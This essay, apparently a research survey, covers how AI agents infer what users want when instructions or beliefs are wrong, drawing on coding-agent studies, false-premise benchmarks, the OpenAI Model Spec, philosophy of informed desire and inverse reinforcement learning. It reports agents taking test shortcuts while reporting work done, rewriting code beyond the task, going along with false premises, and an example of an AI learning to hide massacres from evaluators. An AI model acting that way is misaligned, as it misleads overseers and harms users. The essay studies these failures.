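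These models are now more than a year old. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) tested newer coding agents on tasks in which a test disagreed with the code. Over 12 runs each, most of the 14 combinations of model and software never took a shortcut and then reported the job as done. Codex and Gemini CLI, the coding tools from OpenAI and Google, did so twice. The tasks differ from ImpossibleBench's and the samples are small, so the results don't show how much the rates have fallen.

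### Instructions that have gone out of date

In ordinary projects, instructions can come to contradict the code by accident. Programmers give coding agents a file of standing instructions, then change the code and forget to update the file. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a check of 356 public repositories in which 23% had instruction files that referred to code that no longer existed.

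They built 40 small projects in which the file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might ask for progress messages through the "print" command when every module used a logging system. Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (running GPT-6 Sol) each added a feature to every project. In half of the runs, an extra sentence told the agent to follow the code if the code and documentation differed, and to report the difference.

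| | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the file | 86.4% | 93.9% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code to match the file | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Choices that followed the code, with the extra sentence | 94.4% | 88.3% |

Codex CLI rewrote existing code in 20 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of them. The extra sentence stopped the rewriting, and both agents reported the conflicts they found in every run.

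Xu and Wu attribute the behaviour to how models rank their sources. Models receive the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority, so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. The result with the extra sentence fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, since an agent might obey such a direct order whatever had caused the original behaviour.

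The sentence also assumes that the code is right and the file is out of date. A team that had just decided to move from logging to "print" might update the file before the code, and its project would look the same as one whose file was out of date. Following the code was correct in the experiment because the researchers had defined the file as out of date. In a real project, the agent could often check the version history to see whether the file or the code changed last.

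An agent also has to allow for its own mistakes about the code. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) found that 13.5% of coding agents' claims about how the existing code worked were wrong, compared with 5.5% of their claims about the task. Suppose an agent with that error rate disagrees with a developer on a yes-or-no question, and the developer is right about such questions 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the agent is right in only 42% of their disagreements:

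(0.865 · 0.10) / (0.865 · 0.10 + 0.135 · 0.90) = 0.42

If the developer is right only 70% of the time, the figure rises to 73%. An agent that finds a disagreement should therefore check the code again before it overrides anyone. In Xu and Wu's projects, checking again would have confirmed the conflict.

### False premises inside a request

A user's mistake can also be a factual error. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 300 false premises in *Knowing but Not Correcting*. One request was for a summary of Einstein's speech accepting the Nobel Prize for relativity, although he won the prize for his work on the photoelectric effect.

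Each model received the premise first alone, then inside a longer request that gave some background (such as a thesis), a format, and an instruction that discouraged extra comment. The table shows how often the models corrected the premise when it stood alone, and how often they then accepted a premise they had corrected when it appeared in the longer request.

| Model | Corrected alone | Later accepted inside a task |
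|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 81.2% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 96.3% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 19.3% |

The last column overstates how often a user would see this failure. Chen and colleagues tried up to ten versions of each request and counted a premise as accepted if the model went along with it even once. A model with an independent 20% chance of accepting a false premise on each try would score 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. But the failure wasn't rare, since the median number of tries before a model first complied was between one and four.

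The users in these requests had also asked for no extra comment, but they wrote that instruction believing their assumption was true, so a model that stayed silent about the error would be obeying them only in a literal sense. Someone who asks for "no disclaimers" on a paragraph about Einstein's prize thinks there is nothing to disclaim. The instruction shows that they don't want routine caveats, but it is weak evidence of whether they want a false sentence in their thesis.

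Chen and colleagues argue that the models recognise the error in both conditions and fail when they choose a response. A measure of how unexpected the false words were to Qwen3.5-9B barely changed between conditions. Adjusting its internal activity in a direction associated with correction led the model to correct 58.2% of the premises it had previously accepted. However, some premises, such as those about invented product versions, would be hard for any model to judge, because it can't easily rule out that a company released the product after the model's training ended. Qwen3.5-9B accepted 68.4% of these premises, compared with 28.2% of those that credited someone with the wrong achievement.

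Models also fail without any pressure from a task. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small language model that runs on users' own devices. The model invented answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises, at least 42 percentage points more than comparable small models. However, it wrongly declined only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions. Permission to comment would help only a model that recognises the error but doesn't mention it.

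Coding agents vary just as widely. Parikh also had users insist on something that a project's documentation contradicted, and counted how often an agent went along without mentioning the contradiction. In six replies each, Codex always did so and Claude Code never did. Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, run in a separate coding tool, also never did so in six replies each. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in all six replies in that tool and in three of six in Google's own. The exact rates are uncertain because each scenario was run only three times, but the contrast between Claude Code and Codex matches the one Xu and Wu found.

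Neither study shows how often an assistant would ask the user what they meant. Parikh counts an agent that objects and then complies the same way as one that refuses, and Chen and colleagues use a single category for corrections, refusals and statements that the claim can't be verified.

### What the developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach".

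OpenAI's Model Spec rejects two simple policies in passages quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A model that follows instructions only literally "fails to use its capabilities where they are most needed", in cases that people didn't fully anticipate. But a model that privately decides what someone really wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". The model should instead consider how the user would respond to facts they have overlooked, and raise those facts where appropriate. It shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's decision as a decision they have already made. The same approach applies to instructions from developers and from OpenAI.

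This is close to the robot that explains its plan and then respects the human's decision. Mowshowitz notes that the Spec also tells models not to get around a prohibition by indirect means. Under that rule, the airline upgrade looks like a violation if the airline wanted no changes at all, and like good service if it wanted to sell flexibility. The model would still have to find out which the airline wanted, and the customer can't answer for the airline.

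Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's corresponding document, its constitution for Claude. In the airline case, Anthropic's most concrete advice about mistaken instructions is for the companies that write them. The system card recommends policies precise enough to close loopholes, particularly when a company wants to prevent an outcome and not just one method of reaching it. Stating the outcome is sound advice because, unlike closing each loophole in advance, it helps even a company that hasn't spotted the loophole.

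Most of the measurements above predate the updated Spec. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully follow the Spec. The clearest shortfall by the Spec's standard is that Codex CLI followed the outdated file without mentioning the conflict in 60 of the 80 runs that lacked the extra sentence. Claude Code came closer to OpenAI's rule than OpenAI's own agent did, because it reported the conflict and left the developer to decide. However, it reported the conflict only in its final message, after writing the code. That is early enough if the developer can undo the change, but the bank customer needed to hear about the problem before the chatbot emptied the checking account.

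Developers also have to recognise good behaviour when they test for it. OpenAI uses an automated grader to judge whether responses follow the Spec. To check the scoring rubrics, OpenAI's researchers write hypothetical responses, have people label them, and compare the labels with the results the rubrics give. This can catch errors in how a rubric scores responses that someone has thought of, but it would probably have missed the problem with the airline test, because the test's designers never thought of the upgrade.

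## When correcting the belief would change the goal

OpenAI's Model Spec tells a model to consider how a user would respond to facts they have overlooked. A user who learns those facts may keep the goal and choose another way to reach it, or may drop the goal. The translation agent in the two-switch example allows only for the first response, because it corrects the designer's belief about the wiring but takes her wish for an open door as given. Philosophers have long argued about which wishes should be taken as given.

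### Gin and a diamond

Bernard Williams (1979), in *Internal and External Reasons*, describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that some petrol is gin. Williams thinks it would be odd to say the man has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, and more natural to say that he only thinks he has one. But if the man did drink it, his want and his belief would explain the act in the ordinary way, as something he did for a reason.

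Williams uses the case to refine the simple idea that people have a reason to do whatever serves their desires. He makes two exceptions. A desire gives no reason for an action if the person is wrong to think the action would serve it, or if the desire itself depends on a false belief. (The essay's larger claim is that reasons must connect to some motive the person already has. Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, argues that readers have universally misunderstood the argument for it, but the gin case doesn't depend on that dispute.)

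Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an essay on what goal people should give a very powerful AI, starts from a similar case. Fred wants a diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this could tell Fred, open both boxes, hand him B, burn A, quietly move the diamond into A, or let him learn from his mistake. Yudkowsky rejects the thought that Fred asked for A and got A, so all is well. He states the problem in four ways:

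- Fred would be disappointed with A and happier with B.
- He would predictably look back and wish he had chosen B.
- He wanted the box with the diamond, and asked for A only because he guessed that it was the one.
- If he had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen B.

Yudkowsky says that Fred's *decision* is for box A and his *volition* is for box B. All four statements favour B, so the example doesn't show which one a helper should rely on. But only the third describes a goal Fred already has. The others describe how he would feel or choose with more information, and more information can change goals as well as choices.

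### Means and ends

In the gin case, the man still wants a gin and tonic after he learns what the liquid is, and a helpful bartender can pour him one. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives an example in which correcting the belief would probably change the goal. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Finding a quicker way to arrange the wedding wouldn't help her.

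A single request can contain both kinds of error. The designer in the two-switch example has the wiring backwards, and in the earlier variation she wants the door open only for a courier she wrongly believes is in the corridor. The right action for the agent depends on how many of her beliefs it corrects.

| What the agent serves | Beliefs it corrects | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Her decision | none | presses left and sounds the alarm |
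| The open door | the wiring | presses right |
| What she would want if she knew both facts | the wiring and the courier | presses neither |

The stated reward may not show whether the designer would keep the same goal if her belief were corrected. A second designer could share all the first one's beliefs but want the door open to let in air rather than to get the parcel. Each expects a left press to give her what she wants, so with β = 3 each would reward it 95% of the time. An agent that began 50% sure that its designer wanted the parcel is therefore still 50% sure after reading the reward, even if it knows exactly what she believes. It doesn't know which consequence of an open door she cares about, and the reward doesn't help because she expects the parcel and the air to arrive together.

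A reward written for a day when the designer expected no courier would help show whether she wants the door open only because she expects one. So would asking her, "If nobody were outside, would you still want the door open?" More rewards for the same corridor wouldn't help.

An agent also has to find out what a wish depends on now, which may differ from what first produced it. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, describes a dehydrated traveller called Lonnie, who feels better after drinking water or clear soda and worse after drinking milk. In the passage that Atheist Ethicist (2016) quotes, Lonnie drinks clear liquids on several trips and eventually comes to want them when he feels ill while travelling. He first drank them to feel better, but now wants them for their own sake. If someone then persuaded him that they had never helped, he might go on wanting them.

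### What a fully informed person would want

The last row of the table has a counterpart in theories of what is good for a person. The simplest desire theory holds that whatever people want is good for them, so petrol is good for a man who wants to drink it because he thinks it is gin. The usual fix is to define people's good by what they would want if they knew the relevant facts. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and Williamson, 2013) traces this idea back to Henry Sidgwick in 1874.

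That version needs another change. Someone who wants to see a film should look up the times, but a fully informed version of that person already knows them and doesn't want to look them up. Railton therefore considers what the informed version would want the *actual* person to want. An informed Lonnie would want the dehydrated Lonnie to want water, even if the dehydrated Lonnie wanted milk. Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) gives a similar account of reasons, in which people have reason to do what fully rational versions of themselves would want them to do in their actual circumstances.

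Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable. As Muehlhauser and Williamson explain his case, people can judge some lives only by living them, and living one life can leave a person unable to judge another fairly. The informed self would have to live each life in turn, forgetting the last one each time, and then recover all the memories at once. She may then judge a life differently than she did while living it. The process might drive her mad, or lead her to decide that her actual self, being so limited, would be better off dead. Informed selves from different times might also disagree.

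Connie Rosati added two objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review. The first is that the informed self's advice may lack authority. A woman's informed self needs empathy to understand how her bluntness hurts her friends. If the woman herself has none, she may not care what this advisor wants for her, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie to please an imaginary self who loves it. The second objection is that no such advisor could exist. To appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness from the inside, the advisor would have to be so changeable that she had no character of her own on which to base a preference for either.

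Defenders have offered several replies to these objections. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers Rosati by counting people's ideals for themselves among their existing motives. Anton Tupa, whose thesis Gwern discusses in *Against utilitarianism*, argues that an advisor can assess a life accurately without adopting the viewpoint of the person living it. Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest replacing the single advisor with a parliament of informed selves who vote and trade. These selves would not need amnesia and would have a way to settle disagreements, but none would have the experience to compare every life, and they might still look down on the actual person.

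Norlin makes the most useful reply for an agent, that Rosati's arguments apply to theories requiring *full* information and not to more modest versions. Fumagalli (2025) defends a modest version in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. It uses the informed preferences people can form from accurate information and careful judgement, rather than the ideal preferences they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. How much information they need can vary with the choice. An agent with two switches loses little by using a modest version, because it only has to consider what the designer would want if she knew about the wiring and one corridor.

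Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, compares two cases that help show when correcting a belief would change the goal. In the first, an informed self advises the actual person not to drink petrol, and can justify this advice because the person already wants to stay alive. In the second, a person has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and their informed self has tried vanilla and prefers it. Shemmer argues that the informed self can't justify advising vanilla, because the actual person has no existing goal that vanilla would serve better. Appealing to pleasure would be circular, since a desire theory is supposed to explain what makes something a pleasure.

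Shemmer regards this as a defect in the theory, because most people think a nicer ice cream would be good for them. But it is a reasonable restriction on an agent. The agent may correct beliefs that connect the designer's request to her further goals, such as the belief about the courier, but it may not attribute to her goals that it predicts she would acquire with more experience.

David Enoch raised a more basic difficulty in 2005, quoted in a reader's comment under Gwern's essay. Checking a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. But if people's desires are what *make* things good for them, there is no independent fact that better information would help them track, so there is no obvious reason to prefer informed desires. The difficulty is smaller for an agent interpreting a request, because the designer usually already had a goal, and a false belief about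 how to achieve it led her to express it badly.

### Keeping to what the designer intended

The agent could instead keep the goal the designer had and correct only her beliefs about how to reach it. It would then be inferring a goal that exists, rather than predicting what she would have chosen if she had known more. She can also correct a wrong inference by saying "No, I meant the door", but it is harder for her to contest a claim about what she would think in other circumstances. An agent that relies on such predictions may mistake its own opinions for hers.

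This policy still requires deciding which goal to keep. The designer intended to open the door only as a way to get her parcel. An agent that keeps the goal of opening the door will open it even though there is no parcel in the corridor.

Yudkowsky's notion of distance offers a way to decide. An extrapolation of someone's wishes is short-distance if they would readily agree with it once they heard the explanation, medium-distance if they would need a long education first, and long-distance if they would find it incomprehensible. He thinks people helping others should normally stay within short distance. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his disagreement decides the matter. The courier case is well within short distance, since the designer would need to hear only one sentence.

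Yudkowsky doesn't apply the same limit to a very powerful AI. He denies that it would help Fred to have a genie that explained why a wish was dangerous and then granted it if he insisted. His proposal for humanity extrapolates much further, to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people they wished to be. But he would let a distant extrapolation veto an action more easily than require one. On that principle, a prediction that the designer would drop her goal could justify leaving the door shut, but the agent would need much stronger support to act on a prediction that she would adopt a new one.

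If the agent can reach the designer, it usually doesn't have to guess which goal she has. Suppose opening the door gains 1 if she wants the air and loses 0.5 in heat if she wants only the parcel, and telling her about the corridor first loses 0.1 in delay. If the agent thinks the two goals are equally likely, the expected value is 0.25 for opening the door, 0 for leaving it shut, and 0.4 for telling her and waiting for her answer. If the agent can't reach her, it should open the door unless it is more than two thirds sure that she wants only the parcel.

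### Goals about things that do not exist

A comment under Muehlhauser and Williamson's essay describes a general recipe behind proposals like Yudkowsky's. The AI learns how a person makes decisions, separates what they ultimately value from what they believe, replaces their beliefs with its own, and reruns the decision. Someone about to drink bleach, believing it is water, then gets water. The recipe also works in the gin case, because the true model contains gin. It assumes that the person's values still refer to something after the AI replaces their beliefs.

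Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants ghosts to *be* happy, and wouldn't be satisfied with a false impression that they were. If there are no ghosts, nothing in an accurate model of the world matches what this person wants.

Wentworth represents a person as choosing the action a that maximises

E_H[u(Z) | a]

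where u is the person's utility function and E_H is an average computed in their own model of the world. Z stands for latent variables, which are things the person infers and does not observe directly, such as trees, cars and other people's feelings. People care about the real values of these variables, but the variables belong to the person's model and may have no counterpart outside it.

An AI could try to maximise the person's estimate of u. Wentworth imagines an AI that asks people to rank possible worlds by looking at pictures of them. People rank a world lower if they see mass graves in its news reports, but may notice nothing wrong if a massacre goes unreported. The AI may then learn that people prefer massacres to stay out of the news. The robot hand that only looked as if it was grasping a ball is an example of the same problem.

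Asking people to rank the AI's *actions* would not solve the problem. They can't work out all the consequences, their models may predict them wrongly, and some actions may not fit their models. A premodern person, for example, might have no way to think about genetic engineering. The AI could use its own, better model instead, but then it may find nothing to use as Z. People's behaviour can't fully determine u either, because it depends only on their estimates and gives no information about things their choices never affect, such as the happiness of strangers they will never meet.

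The pointers problem is to find which things in the world, if any, a person's latent variables correspond to, and to say what "correspond" means. Wentworth thinks some variables clearly do correspond to something. Trees form a pattern that recurs across the Earth, and an observer can learn about others by studying one, so even an alien with a very different model could discover the pattern. The concepts of a ghost and a perpetual-motion machine probably have no counterpart. Mechergui and Sreedharan avoid this difficulty by assuming that the user and robot share the same states, while Lang and Forré avoid it by assuming a linear map between human and model features.

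When a goal refers to something that doesn't exist, its exact wording can change how the agent's plans are evaluated. If a designer rewards the total happiness of all ghosts, the total is zero whatever the agent does, so it acts only on her other goals. If she requires the ghost in her house to be content, no plan will succeed, whereas every plan will succeed if she requires that no ghost suffer. She might have thought these three goals were equivalent because she believed she had exactly one ghost to look after.

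### Carrying a goal into a new model

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a mechanical way to transfer an agent's goals from one model of its environment to another. He calls such a model an ontology. An ontological crisis occurs when the agent replaces its model and its goal may no longer have a clear meaning. For example, programmers might tell an agent with a model based on classical physics to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model, atoms may no longer exist in it as distinct objects. Defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings would avoid the crisis, but de Blanc rejects this because people want the agent to change the world and not just its readings.

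He had in mind one agent replacing its own model, but the designer's believed model can serve as the old model O₀ and the agent's true model as the new model O₁. Each has a finite number of hidden states, a matrix Tˣ that describes the dynamics for each action x, and a matrix A that gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. Both models have the same actions and possible readings.

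The method is to find a map φ from each new state to a probability distribution over old ones. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states under that distribution. De Blanc wants φ to depend only on how the models behave, not on what their states are called. If the models have the same structure, φ should match their states one to one, and if their structures are nearly the same, φ should nearly do so.

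He also uses a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, although it need not be a true inverse. Each model should be able to predict the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, the agent can translate its state into the old model, apply the action there, and translate the result back. De Blanc measures the errors with D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence summed over the columns of a matrix, and chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

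Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The sums run over the actions. (The printed formula has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ in the second and fourth terms. That disagrees with de Blanc's own description, and in his example the matrices have the wrong sizes to multiply. The version here follows the description.)

In the example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran a search ten times from random starting points, and the best result gave this map.

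| New cell | Matching old cell | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about 50% each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect. The match is imperfect because four cells can't represent every position in a corridor of five. Moving right from the new middle cell always takes the agent to cell 4, but translating into the old model and back gives cell 4 a probability of only 36% and the right-hand end 50%.

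The ends of the corridor are easy to match because the agent can see them. But the designer might instead have wanted the agent in the third of the four cells, which is one step from the right-hand end and two steps from the left. In the longer corridor, the cell one step from the right is cell 4, while the cell two steps from the left is the middle cell. De Blanc's map gives the full value to cell 4 and about half to the middle cell. If the designer chose the third cell because it was two steps from a door at the left end, the map gives the wrong answer, and no further comparison of the two models will correct it. The agent needs to know why she wanted that cell, just as it needed to know why she wanted the door open.

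De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models. It is also weak when a goal refers to something that doesn't exist, because φ assigns every new state to some old state even when there is nothing to transfer. For example, a designer might believe that a ghost in her house is content when there is milk in its bowl and restless when the bowl is empty, though she can see only the bowl. The true model contains the bowl and no ghost, but its two states behave exactly like hers. φ therefore matches "full bowl" perfectly with "content ghost", and the agent keeps putting out milk.

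By de Blanc's standard this is a flawless transfer, since the names of the states don't matter. But learning that there is no ghost might matter a great deal to the designer. If the agent asked whether to keep putting out the milk, she might tell it to stop, or she might say that her grandmother always did it and she would like to keep it up.

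## What goes wrong when the designer's beliefs are misjudged

The translation agent opened the door because it knew that the designer had mixed up the two switches. Usually an agent would have to guess this. Suppose an agent knows the wiring and, before seeing any reward, is 95% sure that the designer wants the door open and 5% sure that she wants the alarm to sound. It also assigns probability q to her having mixed up the switches. She then writes a reward for pressing left, which in fact sounds the alarm.

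If she never makes slips, only two explanations fit. Either she wants the door and has the switches reversed, which had a probability of 0.95q, or she wants the alarm and knows the wiring, which had a probability of 0.05(1 − q). So

P(door | left) = 0.95q / (0.95q + 0.05(1 − q))

With q = 0.1 this comes to 68%, and the agent presses right and opens the door. With q = 0.01 it comes to 16%, and the agent sounds the alarm. The two agents have the same reward, the same knowledge of the wiring and the same opinion about doors, and differ only in how common they think this mistake is. The agent's choice changes at q = 0.05, where a designer who mixed up the switches is exactly as likely as one who wants the alarm.

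The agent might try to settle the matter by waiting for more rewards. The table shows the probability that she wants the door if she keeps rewarding the left press. These probabilities now allow for independent slips, with β = 3.

| Rewards for pressing left | q = 0 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| One | 49% | 53% | 75% |
| Two | 4% | 19% | 68% |
| Very many | 0% | 16% | 68% |

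The second reward is informative, because one left press could be a slip but two probably aren't. After that, each reward fits both explanations equally well, so the probability hardly changes. The agent with q = 0 can't attribute the rewards to a false belief, so it becomes certain that she wants the alarm.

### Any goal can fit any behaviour

The agent with the switches knows how the designer reasons, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who doesn't. They use "planner" for the process that turns a person's reward R into a policy π, including the person's biases and false beliefs. A planner p and a reward R explain the policy if p(R) = π.

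Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward, some planner produces π from that reward. A planner that ignores the reward and always produces π is enough to prove this. An observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every state, but nothing about the planner, therefore can't rule out any reward. Watching the person in more environments might not help. Whatever policy the observer follows, there is also some reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward.

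People normally deal with this much freedom by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something, and find that it favours explanations nobody would accept. Three of these fit any policy:

- The person wants nothing and follows the policy regardless.
- The person wants to take exactly the actions they take, and always picks the highest immediate reward.
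- The person wants to avoid exactly the actions they take, and always picks the lowest immediate reward.

Suppose the shortest program that produces any explanation is 10,000 bits long. Running it yields the policy, and a few extra lines turn the policy into any of these three. If those lines take 200 bits, none of the three needs more than 10,200 bits.

A sensible explanation of a person's behavior probably has to be long, because it has to record how large each of the person's errors is. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's wants and errors would contain many facts like this. The person's policy doesn't determine these facts either, since people disagree about which choices are errors. Armstrong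 and Mindermann call this part of the argument a conjecture, and how simple an explanation is also depends on the programming language used to write it.

Their result about signs is the one most relevant to the switches. Every planner p has an opposite, −p, which responds to any reward as p would respond to the negative of that reward. If p and R explain a policy, then −p and −R explain it too, and the second description is hardly longer than the first. With two switches, believing the wiring is reversed has the same effect as the minus sign. A designer who wants the door but has the switches backwards therefore acts the same as one who wants the alarm and has them right. Choosing the simpler explanation can't reliably distinguish the two. If either is simpler, it is the one in which the designer wants the alarm, because it needs only one picture of the wiring.

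Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that no amount of observation can supply them. The 95% for the door is one such assumption.

Gong and Zhang reply that the theorem applies only when the reasoning is unknown. They model a rating as the result of a computation C(R, M), where R is a reward and M is a believed model. An observer who can choose any C can make any reward fit any ratings. But if C is fixed, each pair of reward and belief predicts particular ratings, so the observer can reject the pairs that predict badly.

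They are right about what the theorem covers, but assuming how the designer reasons helps only if we also limit what she might believe. A perfectly rational designer who rewards the left press could want the door, the alarm or anything else she thinks the left switch brings about. GeReL's priors make some beliefs unlikely, and the agent with the switches considers only two possible beliefs. These limits are also assumptions, and the agent's conclusion depends on how accurate they are.

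### Nearly right about the dynamics

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that a roughly correct idea of the designer's beliefs isn't enough to guarantee that an agent infers the right goal. If the dynamics the learner assumes differ at all from those the person plans with, the learned reward may have different optimal policies from the true one. The theorem covers every model of behaviour in which only an action's expected reward matters, not how that reward is divided among the action's possible results. That includes perfect rationality, noisy rationality and the maximum-entropy model.

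The theorem requires *exactly* the same optimal policies, though Skalse and Abate expected that nearly correct dynamics would give similar ones. In their later sensitivity paper, they find that nearly correct dynamics don't guarantee this either. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where the orders are opposite. Two unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. For any two different sets of dynamics, however close, no learner of this kind can guarantee a distance below 0.5. They prove the same about the discount factor. By contrast, noisy rationality tolerates any error in β.

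To see how a tiny error can matter so much, suppose that pressing a button leads to one of two rooms. The designer thinks the chances are 50% each, but they are really 51% for the first room and 49% for the second. If the first room is worth 1,000 to her and the second is worth −1,000, she expects the button to be worth nothing, but it is really worth 20. She therefore acts like someone who doesn't care about the rooms. Someone with the opposite values would act the same way, though the button is worth −20 to them, so the observer can't tell the three people apart by their behaviour.

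The result describes the worst case over all possible rewards, which here requires rewards fifty times larger than what is at stake. If no reward could exceed 10, the same error would change the button's value by at most 0.2. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided the set still includes the true reward.

They also give an example without huge rewards. On a slippery grid, pressing "right" moves the agent straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward might give 1 for each of these moves. Another might give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. Someone who believes the floor is slippery will be equally willing to press "right" under either reward. On a firm floor, where "right" always moves the agent straight right,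 pressing it earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

Even an agent that knew exactly what this person believed about the floor couldn't tell which reward they had. The theorem therefore doesn't justify assuming that designers are right about the world, because an agent that assumes this faces the same ambiguity and also misreads the behaviour.

### When small errors stay small

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* starts with bad news of its own. Take any environment with continuous actions, any set of demonstrations and any model of the demonstrator. It is possible to invent a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, in every state and for every reward, but whose real reward is very far from the one the model infers. (The squared error is more than half the largest possible.)

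An almost perfect model of how people choose can still be wrong about what a person wants if that person has a quirk affecting exactly the actions in the data. Suppose people choose a point between 0 and 1, usually near the one they like best, and the only recorded choice is 0.9. The model infers that this person likes high numbers. But perhaps people who like numbers below 0.001 are strongly drawn to a tiny interval around 0.9, and this person is one of them.

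Hong and colleagues think such people are unlikely to exist, and prove a reassuring result for better-behaved ones. If θ* is the true list of reward parameters and θ̃ the inferred one, then on average

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts, averaged over the states the person visits. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as a reward parameter rises, an action that has become less attractive must not become more attractive again. The proof also assumes that only one reward fits the data best.

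For a person with false beliefs about the dynamics, they add

D ≤ 2 · |A| · R_max · Δ / (1 − γ)²

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max the largest reward and Δ the largest gap between the two sets of dynamics, found by adding up the differences in probability. The error in the reward therefore has a ceiling that falls in proportion to the error about beliefs.

The ceiling on D is very high. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9 and Δ = 0.01 (the gap between a 50% chance and a 50.5% chance), the formula allows D to be as large as 8. In the switch example, a model that has the designer's belief completely backwards is off by only 2.7. The formula shows that improving the model of the designer's beliefs eventually reduces the error, but it gives no useful guarantee for belief errors of realistic size.

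The experiments are more encouraging. When the simulated people in their grid worlds underestimated the randomness by varying amounts, the error in the inferred reward grew more slowly than the error in the learner's model of them. The researchers also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching a distant landing pad. The learner's estimate of the reward steadily improved as its model of the players moved from near-perfect play towards the imitation. But every step in that test made the model more accurate, whereas a real attempt to improve a model may fix one error and introduce another.

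Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues' analysis because two rewards can have close parameters and still rank policies in opposite orders, several rewards usually fit the data equally well, and the analysis doesn't establish when strong log-concavity holds. The two papers conflict less than this suggests, because they consider different ranges of possible rewards. In the Lunar Lander tests, the learner only had to find one number, the position of the landing pad, while Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward. An agent that can narrow the possible goals to a few can work with a rougher idea of the designer's beliefs.

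The kind of error may also matter more than its size. *Human irrationality* (2021) finds that a robot that wrongly assumes noisy rationality can infer rewards very badly. Its inferences are often much better if it identifies the right type of bias, such as short-sightedness, even if it gets the strength wrong. The switch example is similar. If 30% of designers have the switches reversed and the agent puts the figure at 10%, it assigns the door a probability of 68% instead of 89%. It still opens the door, whereas an agent that never considered the reversal would sound the alarm.

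### Options the designer never considered

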